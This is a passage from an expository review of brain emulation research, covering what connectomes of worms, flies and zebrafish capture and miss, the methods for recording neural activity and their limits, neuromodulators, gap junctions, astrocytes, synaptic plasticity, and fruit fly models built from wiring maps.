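Emulating an individual is harder because it requires a map of that particular animal that is accurate where animals differ. In flies, those differences are concentrated in weak connections, where mapping errors are also most common. If learning changed the strength of a connection by 20 percent, and the change showed up as 20 percent more synapses, researchers using present maps could not reliably distinguish it from a proofreading gap. Better reconstruction of the twigs would help, and nothing suggests that it is impossible, but it would require far more proofreading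 than any fly project has done.

Individual variation also complicates testing. When modellers compare a FlyWire model with recordings from other flies, they cannot be sure whether a wrong prediction comes from a fault in the model or from a difference between the animals. Fish Fire&Wire avoids this problem because its activity recordings and wiring diagram come from the same fish.

Nobody has yet mapped a whole mammalian brain, so researchers can't measure how wiring varies between individuals across the whole brain. Individual neurons in a mouse's cortex usually have no exact counterpart in another mouse, so researchers would have to compare cell types or connection patterns. An average map would probably be a poorer substitute for a particular mouse's map than for a particular fly's.

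### What a connectome contains

A finished connectome lists the neurons, their shapes, and the number and position of the synapses between them. The positions matter for fly neurons whose parts work partly independently, because they let a modeller work out from FlyWire which part receives each input.

Researchers infer other information. In FlyWire, software predicts which of six neurotransmitters each neuron releases from the appearance of its synapses. Dorkenwald and colleagues consider the predictions accurate overall but warn that any single one could be wrong. They also assume that each neuron releases only one of the six, although some fly neurons release more than one. Modellers then use the predicted transmitter to decide whether a connection excites or inhibits, and the number of synapses to estimate the connection's strength.

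That estimate is only a stand-in for a synapse's electrical effect. Electron microscope images show neither the effect nor the receptors and ion channels behind it. FlyWire also leaves out gap junctions between neurons, whereas White's team counted about 600 in the worm. Almost none of its support cells, which make up about 13 percent of the cell bodies, have been proofread. Any such map also records only the wiring at one moment, not the activity in it.

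## Recording and stimulating neurons in living brains

Since a connectome does not show neurons' thresholds or the strengths of their synapses, modellers need recordings from living animals to set these values and to test the finished model. An ideal recording would capture every spike of every neuron in a freely moving animal, for long enough to include most of what the animal does. No method comes close, and methods that do well in one respect usually do badly in another.

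### Electrodes

In patch-clamp recording, a researcher presses the tip of a glass pipette against a neuron until the membrane seals to it. An electrode in the pipette measures the cell's voltage with millisecond precision or better, including changes too small to trigger a spike. This is the most direct way to measure thresholds and synaptic strengths, but it works on only one or a few cells at a time. In the worm, researchers must also cut through the tough outer layer and keep the animal still.

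A Neuropixels probe is a thin silicon needle with many electrodes along its length. The electrodes sit between neurons and pick up faint voltage changes from nearby spikes. Each electrode detects several neurons, which software tells apart by the shapes of their spikes. This often requires sampling the voltage 10,000 to 40,000 times a second, according to *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues, 2013). These probes record hundreds to a few thousand neurons with precise timing, but only along the needle's path.

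In very small brains, electrodes do too much damage. Böhm, Wang and Kawashima (2026), in *Voltage imaging in zebrafish using high-speed light-sheet microscopy*, calculate that a 20-micrometre electrode in a larval zebrafish is like a 3-millimetre electrode in a human brain.

### Calcium and voltage imaging

When a neuron fires, calcium flows into it. Researchers can give an animal the gene for a protein that glows more brightly when it binds calcium, then film the brain through a microscope. For zebrafish they often use a light-sheet microscope, which lights up one thin layer of the brain at a time while a camera photographs the whole layer.

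Calcium levels change far more slowly than voltage, and most recordings of a whole zebrafish brain capture only one to four images a second. Some of the fish's motor neurons fire bursts of 40 to 50 spikes a second, so they can fire dozens of times between two images. The recording shows that such a neuron was active but not when it fired each spike.

Voltage indicators are proteins in the cell membrane whose brightness follows the voltage itself, often within a millisecond. The main difficulty is collecting enough light. Photons arrive at random, so if the camera collects N photons from a neuron in one image, the measured brightness varies by a fraction of about

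1/√N

even when the voltage is constant. With 21,000 photons, this noise is about 0.7 percent, small enough for a spike that changes the brightness by several percent to stand out. Taking five times as many images with the same total light leaves 4,200 photons in each and raises the noise to about 1.5 percent. Stronger light would help, but it destroys the indicator faster. *Three-dimensional voltage imaging in live larval zebrafish brains* describes this competition between resolution, speed and signal quality as unavoidable with any kind of microscope.

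Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Voltage imaging of neurons distributed across entire brains of larval zebrafish*, used a microscope that scans 30 layers of the brain 200 times a second and collected about 21,000 photons per neuron in each image. In four fish they obtained usable signals from 12,935 to 19,039 probable neurons, or up to a quarter of the 78,000 neurons they assume a fish of this age has. They lost other cells because the indicator was missing from some regions, the eyes blocked the light, or passing blood cells cast flickering shadows.

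Most of these recordings lasted 35 seconds. The indicator lost half its brightness after about 210 seconds of imaging, although spikes were still visible in a 200-second test. The team had to paralyse the fish because muscle contractions spoiled the signals. Even at 200 images a second, the microscope missed 30 percent of the spikes that were visible in a single layer filmed at 1,000 images a second. Simulations with a slower indicator, whose signal lasts long enough to appear in the next image, missed almost no spikes. Wang and colleagues still need a slower indicator that is also bright enough.

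### How much of a brain researchers can record

Zanichelli and colleagues found in 2025 that no published recording had captured more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution. The closest was calcium imaging of about 80 percent of a larval zebrafish's neurons. In the worm, the figure is about half. In mice, researchers have recorded roughly a million neurons in the cortex, which is between 1 and 2 percent of the brain's neurons. Wang and colleagues' newer result improves speed but not coverage.

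These percentages also depend on the total number of neurons. The 80 percent figure assumes 100,000, but Petkova's team counted at least 116,000 in their fish, which would reduce it to 69 percent.

Coverage says nothing about speed, so Zanichelli and colleagues multiply the number of neurons by the number of samples a second. They count at most 200 samples a second, a compromise between the speeds of electrodes and of calcium imaging. One of the best worm datasets covers about 150 neurons at 1.7 samples a second:

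150 × 1.7 = 255 measurements a second

All 302 neurons at the full rate would give

302 × 200 = 60,400 measurements a second

or about 237 times as many. This probably overstates the gap, since many worm neurons use smooth voltages that change more slowly than spikes. If 20 samples a second were enough for them, the gap would be about 24-fold.

| Recording | Neurons | Samples per second | Measurements per second | Share of whole brain at 200 samples |
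|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, calcium | 150 | 1.7 | 255 | 0.4% |
| Zebrafish, calcium | 80,000 | 1 | 80,000 | 0.4% |
| Zebrafish, voltage | 19,039 | 200 | 3.8 million | 19% |

This ranking partly reverses when recording length is taken into account. A two-hour calcium recording of 70,000 zebrafish neurons at one sample a second contains about 500 million measurements, while 35 seconds of voltage imaging contains about 130 million. The voltage data are better for learning how quickly one neuron affects another, but the calcium data are better for testing a model across a range of behaviour because they include nine tasks.

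Movement also limits recording. The worm recordings covered about 60 freely crawling animals for 16 minutes each. Fish are harder to follow because they swim in bursts of up to 10 cm a second, so researchers usually hold the head in a gel. Some microscopes track a swimming fish by moving its chamber, but this makes the fish swim less often and less far. Testing a model only against restrained animals might miss errors in how it simulates hunting, for example.

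### Stimulating the worm's neurons one at a time

In optogenetics, researchers give neurons a light-sensitive protein so they can switch the neurons on or off with light. The light that makes an indicator glow can also trigger many of these proteins, which makes it hard to stimulate and film a whole brain at once. *TWISP* describes a worm strain whose neurons respond to purple light and carry an indicator that researchers can film without activating the neurons.

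Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, used this strain to map how signals spread through the worm's head. They aimed a laser at a spot the size of one neuron for up to half a second, filmed calcium in the other neurons, and moved to a new target every 30 seconds. Across 113 worms, each recorded for up to 40 minutes, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66 percent of all possible pairs in the head.

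In 1,310 of those pairs, about 6 percent, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. Pairs with a direct synapse passed more often than pairs without one, so the wiring partly predicted which neurons would respond. But many directly wired pairs showed no detectable effect, and some neurons responded strongly to others they were connected to only weakly and indirectly.

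Randi and colleagues then built a model from the connectome. They used the number of synapses to set each connection's strength, and gene expression to set its sign (whether it excites or inhibits). They compared the model's predicted responses with the measured ones on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The model scored below 0, which is worse than predicting the average response for every pair. When they fitted the strengths and signs to the measurements without adding connections, the agreement improved but stayed poor. This is partly because worm neurons also signal through neuropeptides, which can reach cells the neuron has no synapse with.

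The atlas was also better than the connectome at predicting which neurons would be active together in unstimulated worms. But its best result came from driving six neurons that the team chose because they gave the best match.

These results have several limitations. The worms were immobilised, and even when free this strain crawls at less than a fifth of the normal speed. The connectome model had to assume how fast signals travel, and wrong assumptions would make the wiring look less informative than it is. A pair that failed the test may still be connected, because the test leaves many pairs undecided. But these limitations don't account for the strong responses between neurons with almost no wiring between them, so synapse counts are a poor basis for setting the parameters of a worm model. Modellers have begun to check their models against the atlas. *A data-driven biology-based network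 model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* compares its simulated responses with the measured ones.

The same experiment would be much harder in larval zebrafish. At one neuron every 30 seconds, a pass through the worm's 302 neurons takes two and a half hours. A pass through 100,000 zebrafish neurons would take 35 days, but the larvae are usually clear enough to image for only a week or two. Researchers also cannot yet reliably stimulate single neurons in the fish.

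### From correlations to an "effectome"

Suppose a researcher records two neurons, X and Y, whose activity always rises and falls together. X may drive Y, or a third neuron outside the recording may drive both. A model of either arrangement fits the data perfectly, and a longer recording of the same sort would not distinguish them. If the researcher stimulates X with a laser, Y responds only if X drives it. This problem occurs in practice. Sourmpis and colleagues' generic network fitted ordinary activity well but failed when light perturbed the circuit.

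Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024), in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, propose a way to measure these causal effects across a whole fly brain. An effectome is a map of how strongly each neuron influences each other neuron. In a simplified version of their model, L is the laser's signal, Z is the unseen shared input, and

X = αL + Z,  Y = βX + Z

The aim is to find β, the direct effect of X on Y. With the laser off and β = 0, X and Y both equal Z, so an ordinary regression gives an effect of 1 where there is none. But the experimenter controls the laser and can vary it at random, so that it has nothing to do with Z. Any relation between the laser and Y must then pass through X, and

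β = Cov(L, Y) / Cov(L, X)

where Cov measures how far two quantities vary together. Economists use the same method, known as instrumental variables, when they cannot run a controlled experiment.

A fly has more than 10 billion pairs of neurons, too many to estimate the effects within each pair from scratch. Only about 0.01 percent of the pairs share a synapse, so Pospisil and colleagues initially assume that neurons in the other pairs have almost no direct effect on each other, which leaves roughly 1.5 million effects to estimate. They can still correct this assumption with enough data where it is wrong. In their simulations, it reduced the data needed by orders of magnitude. They also calculate that the circuits with the largest influence on the fly's brain involve few neurons each, so laboratories could study them one at a time.

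So far this plan has been tested only on simulated brains. The simulations used a slightly altered version of the connectome to set the true effects of neurons on each other, which guaranteed that the connectome would be a good starting point. If flies resemble worms in how much signalling bypasses synapses, the method would need far more data than the simulations suggest. Its equations are also linear, whereas real effects can change with an animal's state.

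### The physical limits in a mammal's brain

Marblestone and colleagues asked what it would take to record every neuron in a mouse's brain a thousand times a second. At one bit per sample, 75 million neurons produce 75 billion bits a second, which they round up to 100 billion. A modern network cable can carry that much. Compression would reduce the data rate, because a neuron that fires five times a second on average needs only about 45 bits a second instead of 1,000.

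It is harder to collect the data without harming the brain. Brain tissue can warm by about 2 °C for some hours without severe damage. Blood carries away roughly 0.038 watts per gram for each degree of warming, so for a half-gram mouse brain the limit is

0.038 × 0.5 × 2 ≈ 0.04 watts

or about half a billionth of a watt per neuron. Marblestone and colleagues also assume that implants should displace no more than 1 percent of the brain's volume. Shared equally, that gives each neuron a device smaller than a cube 4 micrometres on a side, which would have to detect spikes and send out the results.

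Imaging from outside the brain avoids implants, but brain tissue scatters visible light after 25 to 200 micrometres. Even at 200 micrometres, only e^(−10) of the light, or about 1 part in 22,000, travels 2 mm without scattering. Larval zebrafish are useful for imaging because their brains are small and nearly transparent.

Other methods also have obstacles. The number of neurons researchers could record with electrodes doubled about every seven years from the 1950s to 2013. At that pace, going from 5,000 neurons to 70 million would take almost a century, although growth has been faster recently. Magnetic resonance imaging is too slow and coarse. One proposal is to have each neuron write its activity into a strand of DNA, which researchers would read after the animal dies, but the enzymes that would do the writing work at irregular speeds.

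Marblestone and colleagues call their figures first approximations, and cooling the brain might relax the heat limit. They conclude that every existing method would need to improve by orders of magnitude, but not that the recording is impossible.

### Inferring activity from structure

Zanichelli and colleagues expect maps of mammalian brains to be complete long before recordings are, because dead tissue does not overheat and researchers can take years to image it. They therefore plan to start with small animals. This plan requires recordings, stimulation experiments and a molecularly labelled connectome, preferably all from the same individuals.

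Datasets that pair recordings with wiring, such as Fish Fire&Wire, are starting to appear. In *Connectivity and Dynamics Across an Entire Vertebrate Brain*, Chen (2026) reports matching activity to anatomy for most of the neurons in one larval zebrafish. Davy Deng, a doctoral student at MIT, argues in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* for starting with the worm and adding the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

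The worm atlas suggests that such additions are necessary, since even the best-fitting strengths for the wired connections left much of the signal flow unexplained. But a rule learned in the worm may not apply to animals whose neurons mostly spike, so the zebrafish is the more relevant test for mammals. Researchers could then check the rule's predictions in mice against the neurons they can record, most of which are in the cortex, near the surface. Deeper in the brain, they would have to rely on electrodes, which record from a few thousand cells at most.

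## What wiring diagrams leave out, from chemical signals to learning

If modellers have to use a dead brain to infer how a mammal's deeper neurons behave, the scan must contain whatever determines that behaviour. A standard connectome omits several things that might help determine it. Zanichelli and colleagues list neuromodulators, gap junctions and glia among these, and say that nobody knows which of them a faithful emulation needs. An omission matters if changing the missing property changes what the animal does. It is less of a problem if a better scan could record the property, or if modellers could infer it from other data.

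### Neuromodulators

Neuromodulators such as dopamine typically bind to receptors that set off chemical reactions inside the receiving cell. For seconds or longer, those reactions change how easily ion channels open or how much transmitter the cell's synapses release. The conductances and synaptic strengths in a modeller's equations therefore change even though the wiring stays the same.

Much of the evidence comes from the stomach circuit of crabs and lobsters, which Prinz, Bucher and Marder modelled. It has 26 to 30 neurons and produces a fast rhythm for filtering food and a slower one for chewing. *Quantitative Reevaluation of the Effects of Short- and Long-Term Removal* reports that the fast rhythm slows and the neurons fire at different points in the cycle when experimenters cut off the modulators that reach the circuit from elsewhere in the nervous system. The review *Dopamine* reports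 that dopamine alone alters several of the circuit's ion currents, the strength of its synapses and even the site on an axon where spikes begin.

Marder (2015), in *Understanding Brains*, describes a five-neuron model, loosely based on this circuit, that produced many different rhythms when modellers changed only the strengths of its connections. She concludes that a connectome is necessary but only a starting point for understanding what a circuit does.

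In the worm, researchers have drafted a map of one large class of modulators, the neuropeptides. Isabel Beets and colleagues (2023) tested 55,384 pairings of peptides and receptors outside the animal and found 461 in which the peptide activated the receptor. Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, kept the more sensitive pairings and looked up which neurons make each peptide and each receptor. They linked one neuron to another if the first could make a peptide that the second could detect and both had fibres in the same nerve bundle.

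The resulting peptide network contained 34 percent of all possible links between neurons, compared with 2.5 percent for the synaptic wiring diagram. Allowing peptides to travel between bundles in the same part of the body raised the figure to 44 percent. One pair of neurons, the CAN cells, has no chemical synapses but many peptide links in both directions.

These are only possible links, because a neuron may make a peptide without releasing it, or release too little to affect a distant cell. But the peptides must travel some distance, because 20 of the 23 peptide genes the team checked were active in neurons that touched no cell with the matching receptor.

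Electron microscope images show the small sacs that hold neuropeptides, but not which peptide each sac contains. Antibodies could mark some peptides and receptors, but the worm has over 300 neuropeptides and about 150 genes for known or likely receptors, far more than anyone has labelled in one piece of tissue. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues avoided the problem by using gene activity measured in other worms, which works because each worm neuron has a known counterpart in every other worm.

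A scan of dead tissue is unlikely to capture the exact level of every modulator at the moment of death. This may be a smaller loss, because these levels vary throughout the day in a living brain, and a modeller could start the emulation with typical ones.

### Gap junctions

A gap junction is a cluster of channels that joins the insides of two cells. Current flows through it according to

I = g·(V₂ − V₁)

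where V₁ and V₂ are the two cells' voltages, g is the junction's conductance and I is the current into the first cell. Unlike most chemical synapses, it passes on voltage changes too small to cause a spike, often in both directions and almost without delay.

Choe, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative connectomics reveals stage-specific gap junction rewiring that reshapes avoidance behavior*, showed that adding a gap junction between neurons can change an animal's behavior. Young worms that face starvation or heat can enter a hardy state called dauer. When a dauer worm meets a harmful chemical, it backs away for about one bend of its body, compared with about two for an adult. The team found gap junctions in the dauer's escape circuit that adults lack. They then gave adults a gene that coupled AVB and AVD, two of the neurons these junctions connect. The neurons responded faster, and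 the adults' retreats became about as short as a dauer's. Extra coupling between a different pair, whose junction is not specific to dauers, had no such effect.

Flies depend on gap junctions too. *Gap junctions desynchronize a neural circuit to stabilize insect flight* (Hürkey, Niemeyer and colleagues, 2023) found that gap junctions between flight motor neurons spread out the neurons' firing in time, although the textbook view is that electrical coupling makes neurons fire together. *Gap junction networks in mushroom bodies participate in visual learning and memory* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2016) found that flies need gap junctions in the mushroom body to learn normally from what they see.

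A modeller who leaves out gap junctions may also misread the rest of the circuit. In the early 1980s Marder and Judith Eisen found that nine possible wirings of three types of lobster neuron fitted their recordings. One type seemed to inhibit another directly, but when they killed selected cells with light, they found that the inhibition came through the third type, which was electrically coupled to the inhibited one. Software that fitted synapses to those recordings without allowing for gap junctions could have added a synapse that did not exist.

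Gap junctions are so narrow that researchers often miss them in electron microscope images. Dorkenwald and colleagues think that images twice as sharp in every direction might reveal the fly's gap junctions, but these would produce eight times as much data. Some junctions might still not be visible, because nobody knows how small a working junction can be. Researchers using light on slices of mammalian brain can also miss connections. *Photomapping electrically coupled networks of the mature thalamus and cortex* reports one to four electrical partners for neurons in one part of the thalamus, and describes this as a minimum.

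Molecular labels look more promising. *Toolkits for detailed and high-throughput interrogation of synapses in C. elegans* describes how to make gap-junction proteins glow in worms. In *The components of an electrical synapse as revealed by expansion microscopy*, Cárdenas-García, Ijaz and colleagues (2024) examined the parts of single electrical contacts between zebrafish neurons. A labelled scan could therefore probably locate most gap junctions, but it would indicate their conductance less reliably, because conductance can change quickly. In *Dopamine maintains network synchrony via direct modulation of gap junctions*, Lane, Kick and colleagues (2018) report that dopamine rapidly raises this conductance in the ganglion that drives a crab's heart.

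### Glia

Astrocytes are the glia (support cells) that matter most here. They do not fire spikes, but their internal calcium levels rise and fall. The fine branches of a single astrocyte surround up to 100,000 synapses.

In 2019 Yu Mu, Misha Ahrens and colleagues showed that glial cells called astrocytes can help determine what an animal does. They held larval zebrafish still in front of a moving pattern that normally shifted when the fish tried to swim. When the team stopped the pattern from responding, the fish struggled and then gave up for tens of seconds. Neurons that release norepinephrine, a neuromodulator linked to arousal, fired at each failed attempt, and calcium built up in the fish's astrocytes as the failures accumulated. When the team activated the astrocytes artificially, the fish stopped swimming.

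Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, traced the rest of the pathway. The rise in calcium makes the astrocytes release ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. Enzymes outside the cells turn the ATP into adenosine, which excites neurons that suppress swimming. When a drug blocked the astrocytes' response to norepinephrine, the fish still struggled at first but gave up less. Because a drug can act on other cells, the team also bred fish in which only the astrocytes pumped calcium out. These fish gave up for shorter periods. Caffeine, which blocks adenosine receptors, also made fish less likely to give up.

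A similar pathway exists in mice. In *Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses*, Lefton, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied slices of hippocampus, where norepinephrine weakens synapses. Norepinephrine still had this effect after they deleted the relevant receptor from most of the neurons, but not after they deleted it from astrocytes. A third team found that fruit fly astrocytes respond to some neurotransmitters only after a neuromodulator has made them sensitive, according to The Transmitter's *Astrocytes sense neuromodulators to orchestrate neuronal activity and shape behavior*.

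Quanta Magazine's *Once thought to support neurons, astrocytes turn out to be in charge* (2026) calls astrocytes supervisors, a stronger claim than these experiments support. In the zebrafish, astrocytes turn a burst of norepinephrine into a delayed inhibition that lasts tens of seconds. A modeller might reproduce that with one slow variable for each astrocyte, or even for each brain region, without modelling the cell's chemistry. The model would still need to include the inhibition, because without it the simulated fish would never give up.

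Scans already show where astrocytes are and which synapses they surround. A modeller would still have to measure in living animals how quickly calcium builds up in these cells and how much ATP they release.

### Synaptic strength

The average effect of a spike at a chemical synapse is roughly

mean response = N·p·q

where N is the number of sites that can release a packet of transmitter, p is the probability that each one does so, and q is the receiving cell's response to one packet. A larger synapse has room for more release sites and more receptors, so its size should indicate N and q. The release probability p is harder to see.

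Holler, Köstinger and colleagues (2021) ran the best direct test of whether a synapse's size predicts its strength. They recorded from pairs of connected neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then found the synapses between those same neurons with an electron microscope. Strength rose in proportion to the area of the synapse, which is useful for emulation because electron microscopes measure that area routinely. But the sample was small, covered one kind of connection in one region, and came from slices rather than living brains. Based on the release rates that Nolte and colleagues cite for slices and living brains, a model that took its strengths from a slice would make some synapses five times too strong, assuming that the number of release sites (N) and the response to a single vesicle (q) stay the same.

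Release probability also changes too quickly for a synapse's anatomy to reflect. When Lefton and colleagues used light to make nerve fibres release norepinephrine, synapses weakened within 20 seconds and recovered within two minutes of the light going off. Adding norepinephrine directly made single synapses fail more often, but the successful responses were as large as before. A synapse's size might therefore indicate its usual strength, while its strength at a given moment would depend on the modulators around it.

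Fly modellers mostly rely on the number of synapses between two neurons, and that number depends on how researchers made the map. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) compares nine versions of the circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing. The versions come from four flies and differ in their synapse detectors, filters and stages of proofreading. The number of connections ranged from 15,440 to 28,942, and changes in the processing alone could matter as much as the choice of fly. A circuit model tuned to one version may therefore fail on another.

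### Plasticity

Many experiments on learning at synapses have tested spike-timing-dependent plasticity. Under this rule, a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weakens if the order is reversed. Let Δt be the time of the receiving neuron's spike minus the time of the sender's. The change in strength is

Δw = A₊·e^(−Δt/τ₊) if Δt > 0

Δw = −A₋·e^(Δt/τ₋) if Δt < 0

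A₊ and A₋ set the largest possible change, and the time constants τ₊ and τ₋ are typically tens of milliseconds. If A₊ is 1 percent and τ₊ is 20 ms, a gap of 10 ms strengthens the synapse by 0.6 percent. The usual explanation is that calcium enters the receiving cell through NMDA receptors when transmitter arrives while the cell's voltage is high. A large, brief rise in calcium strengthens the synapse, and a smaller, longer one weakens it.

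Guo-qiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo measured this curve in 1998 by pairing spikes 60 times, once a second, in rat neurons growing in a dish. The rule may not hold in a living brain. Many laboratories bathe tissue in a higher concentration of calcium than the brain's, because it makes synapses more reliable. Yanis Inglebert and colleagues (2020) repeated the pairings in slices of hippocampus at lower concentrations. At 1.3 and 1.5 millimolar, close to the level in a living brain, pairs of single spikes had no lasting effect. At 1.8 millimolar, they weakened the synapse whichever neuron fired first. The team needed bursts of spikes or faster firing to strengthen it. A dish also lacks the normal supply of neuromodulators, and neurons in an animal don't fire in neat pairs once a second.

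A different rule seems to operate in the hippocampus of living mice. Some neurons there, called place cells, fire when the animal is in a particular spot. In 2017 Katie Bittner, Jeffrey Magee and colleagues found that a neuron can become a place cell in a single lap of a track. A plateau potential, a long surge of voltage that begins in the dendrites, triggers the change. It strengthens synapses that were active up to several seconds before or after it, even if they had not made the neuron fire. Bittner and colleagues named this behavioural-timescale plasticity. At a gap of 2 seconds, the formula for spike timing gives a change of e^(−100), effectively zero. A mouse running at 25 cm a second covers half a metre in that time, so the neuron can learn to fire well before the mouse reaches the place where the plateau occurred.

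A scan cannot show a learning rule directly because it captures each synapse only once, rather than before and after learning. Researchers might label some of the enzymes and receptors involved, but would still need experiments on living animals to find out how those molecules change a synapse over hours or days.

### What a frozen emulation could do

Modellers can avoid the problem for a time by building a frozen emulation, in which the synapses never change. If the synapses' strengths were right, the emulation could recognise a face, use language and recall events from before the scan. It could also hold a phone number in mind for as long as the neurons involved kept firing. A frozen model of a zebrafish that included astrocytes could give up swimming after repeated failures, because that change depends on calcium and adenosine and does not require new synapses.

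A frozen emulation could not learn anything that outlasted its ongoing neural activity. Its condition would partly resemble that of the patient Henry Molaison. In 1953 surgeons removed much of his hippocampus on both sides, and afterwards he could talk and remember much of his earlier life but formed almost no new memories of events. He could still improve at skills such as drawing while watching his hand in a mirror, so most of his brain was still learning. A frozen emulation would be more impaired. It could not adjust to the differences between its old body and a simulated one, or correct small errors in its own settings, as living neurons do to some extent.

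How long the missing learning would go unnoticed depends on the brain region and the task. The voltage recordings of zebrafish are too short to reveal slow learning, so a frozen model, which cannot learn, might match them well. But a mouse can form a place cell in one lap, so a frozen model of its hippocampus could diverge from the real one within a minute of the mouse entering an unfamiliar room. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models by whether they can learn over seconds, days or years. A frozen emulation would be useful for studying perception or movement, but it would not reach even Sandberg and Bostrom's species-generic level, which includes the animal's normal learning.

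### Cell type or individual history

Researchers disagree about how many of these missing properties they would have to measure in each brain. On one view, most of them follow from cell type, because neurons of one type use largely the same genes and so should have similar channels, receptors and learning rules. Laboratories could measure each type once, and a scan would only have to identify every neuron's type and record its wiring. This would take far fewer measurements than testing every neuron. In 2023 Kimberly Siletti and colleagues sorted the cells of the human brain into only about 3,300 groups by gene activity.

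The fly model by Shiu and colleagues gives this view some support, since it passed most of its tests even though every neuron had the same electrical properties. The worm's neuropeptide map also relies on this view, because the gene data came from other worms. Modulators may hide some differences between individuals. *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output* reports that several modulators acting together made the stomach rhythms of different crabs more alike.

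Others hold that a neuron's properties depend on what has happened to it. Memory is the obvious example, since two neurons of the same type can have synapses of very different strengths. The worm's escape neurons are of the same types in dauers and adults but have different gap junctions. Lane and colleagues found that motor neurons of a single type in the crab's heart ganglion had different membrane conductances, even within one crab, yet fired in step. Serotonin put them out of step, but dopamine did not, apparently because dopamine also strengthened the gap junctions between them. A model that gave all the cells the same conductances could reproduce their normal rhythm but miss the effect of serotonin.

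Averaging the properties of synapses or neurons can also mislead. Suppose one synapse releases transmitter for 10 percent of spikes and produces 0.9 mV each time, while another releases it for 90 percent and produces 0.1 mV. Both have a mean effect of 0.09 mV per spike. A synapse with the average of each property would release transmitter half the time and produce 0.5 mV, for a mean of 0.25 mV, almost three times the true value. Jorge Golowasch, Marder and colleagues demonstrated the same problem in 2002 when they averaged the conductances of model neurons that fired alike and got a neuron that fired differently.

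The cell-type view therefore cannot be right about everything, but it doesn't need to be, because its supporters can read the wiring and the size of each synapse from the individual brain and use type averages for everything else. The remaining dispute is whether those other properties vary within a type in ways that affect behaviour and that a scan would miss.

To test whether scans capture enough about individual neurons to predict a circuit's behaviour, experimenters could raise genetically similar animals under different conditions, such as well fed or starved, trained or untrained. They would measure the thresholds, conductances and synaptic strengths of many neurons of the same type, then scan the same animals with molecular labels. Modellers would build three models of each circuit, all using that animal's own wiring. One would use average values for each cell type, another the values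 inferred from each cell's appearance and labels, and the third the values measured in each living cell. Each model would then predict how the circuit responds to new stimulation, with and without modulators such as serotonin, because differences between cells may show up only under new conditions.

If the type averages predicted these responses as well as the measured values did, measuring each type once would be enough for that circuit. If only the averages failed, differences between cells of the same type would matter, but a scan could capture them, and the plan to infer function from structure could still work. If the inferred values failed too, modellers would need better labels or recordings from the living cells, and Zanichelli and colleagues consider recording from every cell out of reach in mammals.

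No animal is ideal for this experiment. Crab neurons are large enough for electrodes, but nobody has a connectome of the crab's whole brain. Larval zebrafish are small enough to scan whole, but calcium imaging is too slow to measure most of the properties in dispute.

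## Fruit fly models built from wiring and given simulated bodies

The fruit fly is the best animal for testing how much of a brain's function its wiring can predict. Researchers can build a model from a map of the fly's whole brain, then check the model's predictions by switching the same types of neuron on or off in living flies.

### A whole-brain model with one adjustable number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the FlyWire map into a running model of 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Every neuron has the same threshold, 7 mV above rest, and the same time constant, 20 ms. When a neuron fires, it adds to the input of each of its targets an amount

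w = ±n × 0.275 mV

where n is the number of synapses in the connection and the sign depends on the predicted neurotransmitter. The team took the other values from earlier work on flies and adjusted only the 0.275 mV.

This input fades with a time constant of 5 ms, so a single spike raises the target's voltage by at most about 16 percent of w. A connection would need about 160 synapses for one spike to make a resting target neuron fire. If the sending neuron fired 100 times a second, about 50 synapses would be enough, because the effects of successive spikes add up.

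The model's neurons don't fire on their own, so the researchers made some of them fire at a chosen rate and saw which others started to fire. They concentrated on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the tube's largest segment. In their biggest test, the researchers activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, first in the model and then, with light, in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would trigger MN9, and 10 of them made flies lift the proboscis. So did 4 of the 95 types it predicted would have no effect.

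That makes 101 correct predictions out of 106, but answering "no effect" every time would have got 92 right. The model's positive predictions are more impressive, because 10 of the 11 were correct, while 11 types picked at random would probably have included only one or two that had an effect. Without this test, the model's overall success rate falls from 91 to 84 percent.

Some of the model's correct predictions would have been hard to make by counting synapses. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect to the same grooming neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the grooming neuron, apparently because the second also excites neurons that inhibit it. Recordings confirmed the prediction but have not yet confirmed the explanation. The model also predicted, and experiments confirmed,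 that certain taste neurons that researchers had linked to attraction would suppress feeding on weak sugar but not fully suppress it on strong sugar.

The pattern of connection strengths mattered too. When sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, MN9 responded in every run that used the real strengths, but in only 1 run out of 100 when Shiu and colleagues shuffled the strengths among the connections.

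The model wrongly predicted that activating a neuron called Phantom would have no effect. In real flies this extends the proboscis, perhaps because Phantom silences another inhibitory neuron, which is already silent in the model. The model also missed the role of a neuron called Usnea, a role that seems to depend on neuropeptides. Shiu and colleagues do not expect the model's firing rates to be accurate, so most of the tests concern whether a neuron responds at all. The tests also cover only feeding and grooming, which rely on fairly short pathways from sense organs to motor neurons.

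### Learning the missing values

Modellers can also train a network to find values that a connectome lacks. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled the part of the visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types. They assumed that neurons of one type share a time constant and a resting voltage, and that all synapses from one given type to another are equally strong. This left 734 unknown values, compared with over a million in a model without a connectome. They then adjusted the unknowns, without using recordings of neural activity, until the network could help estimate how things moved in video clips.

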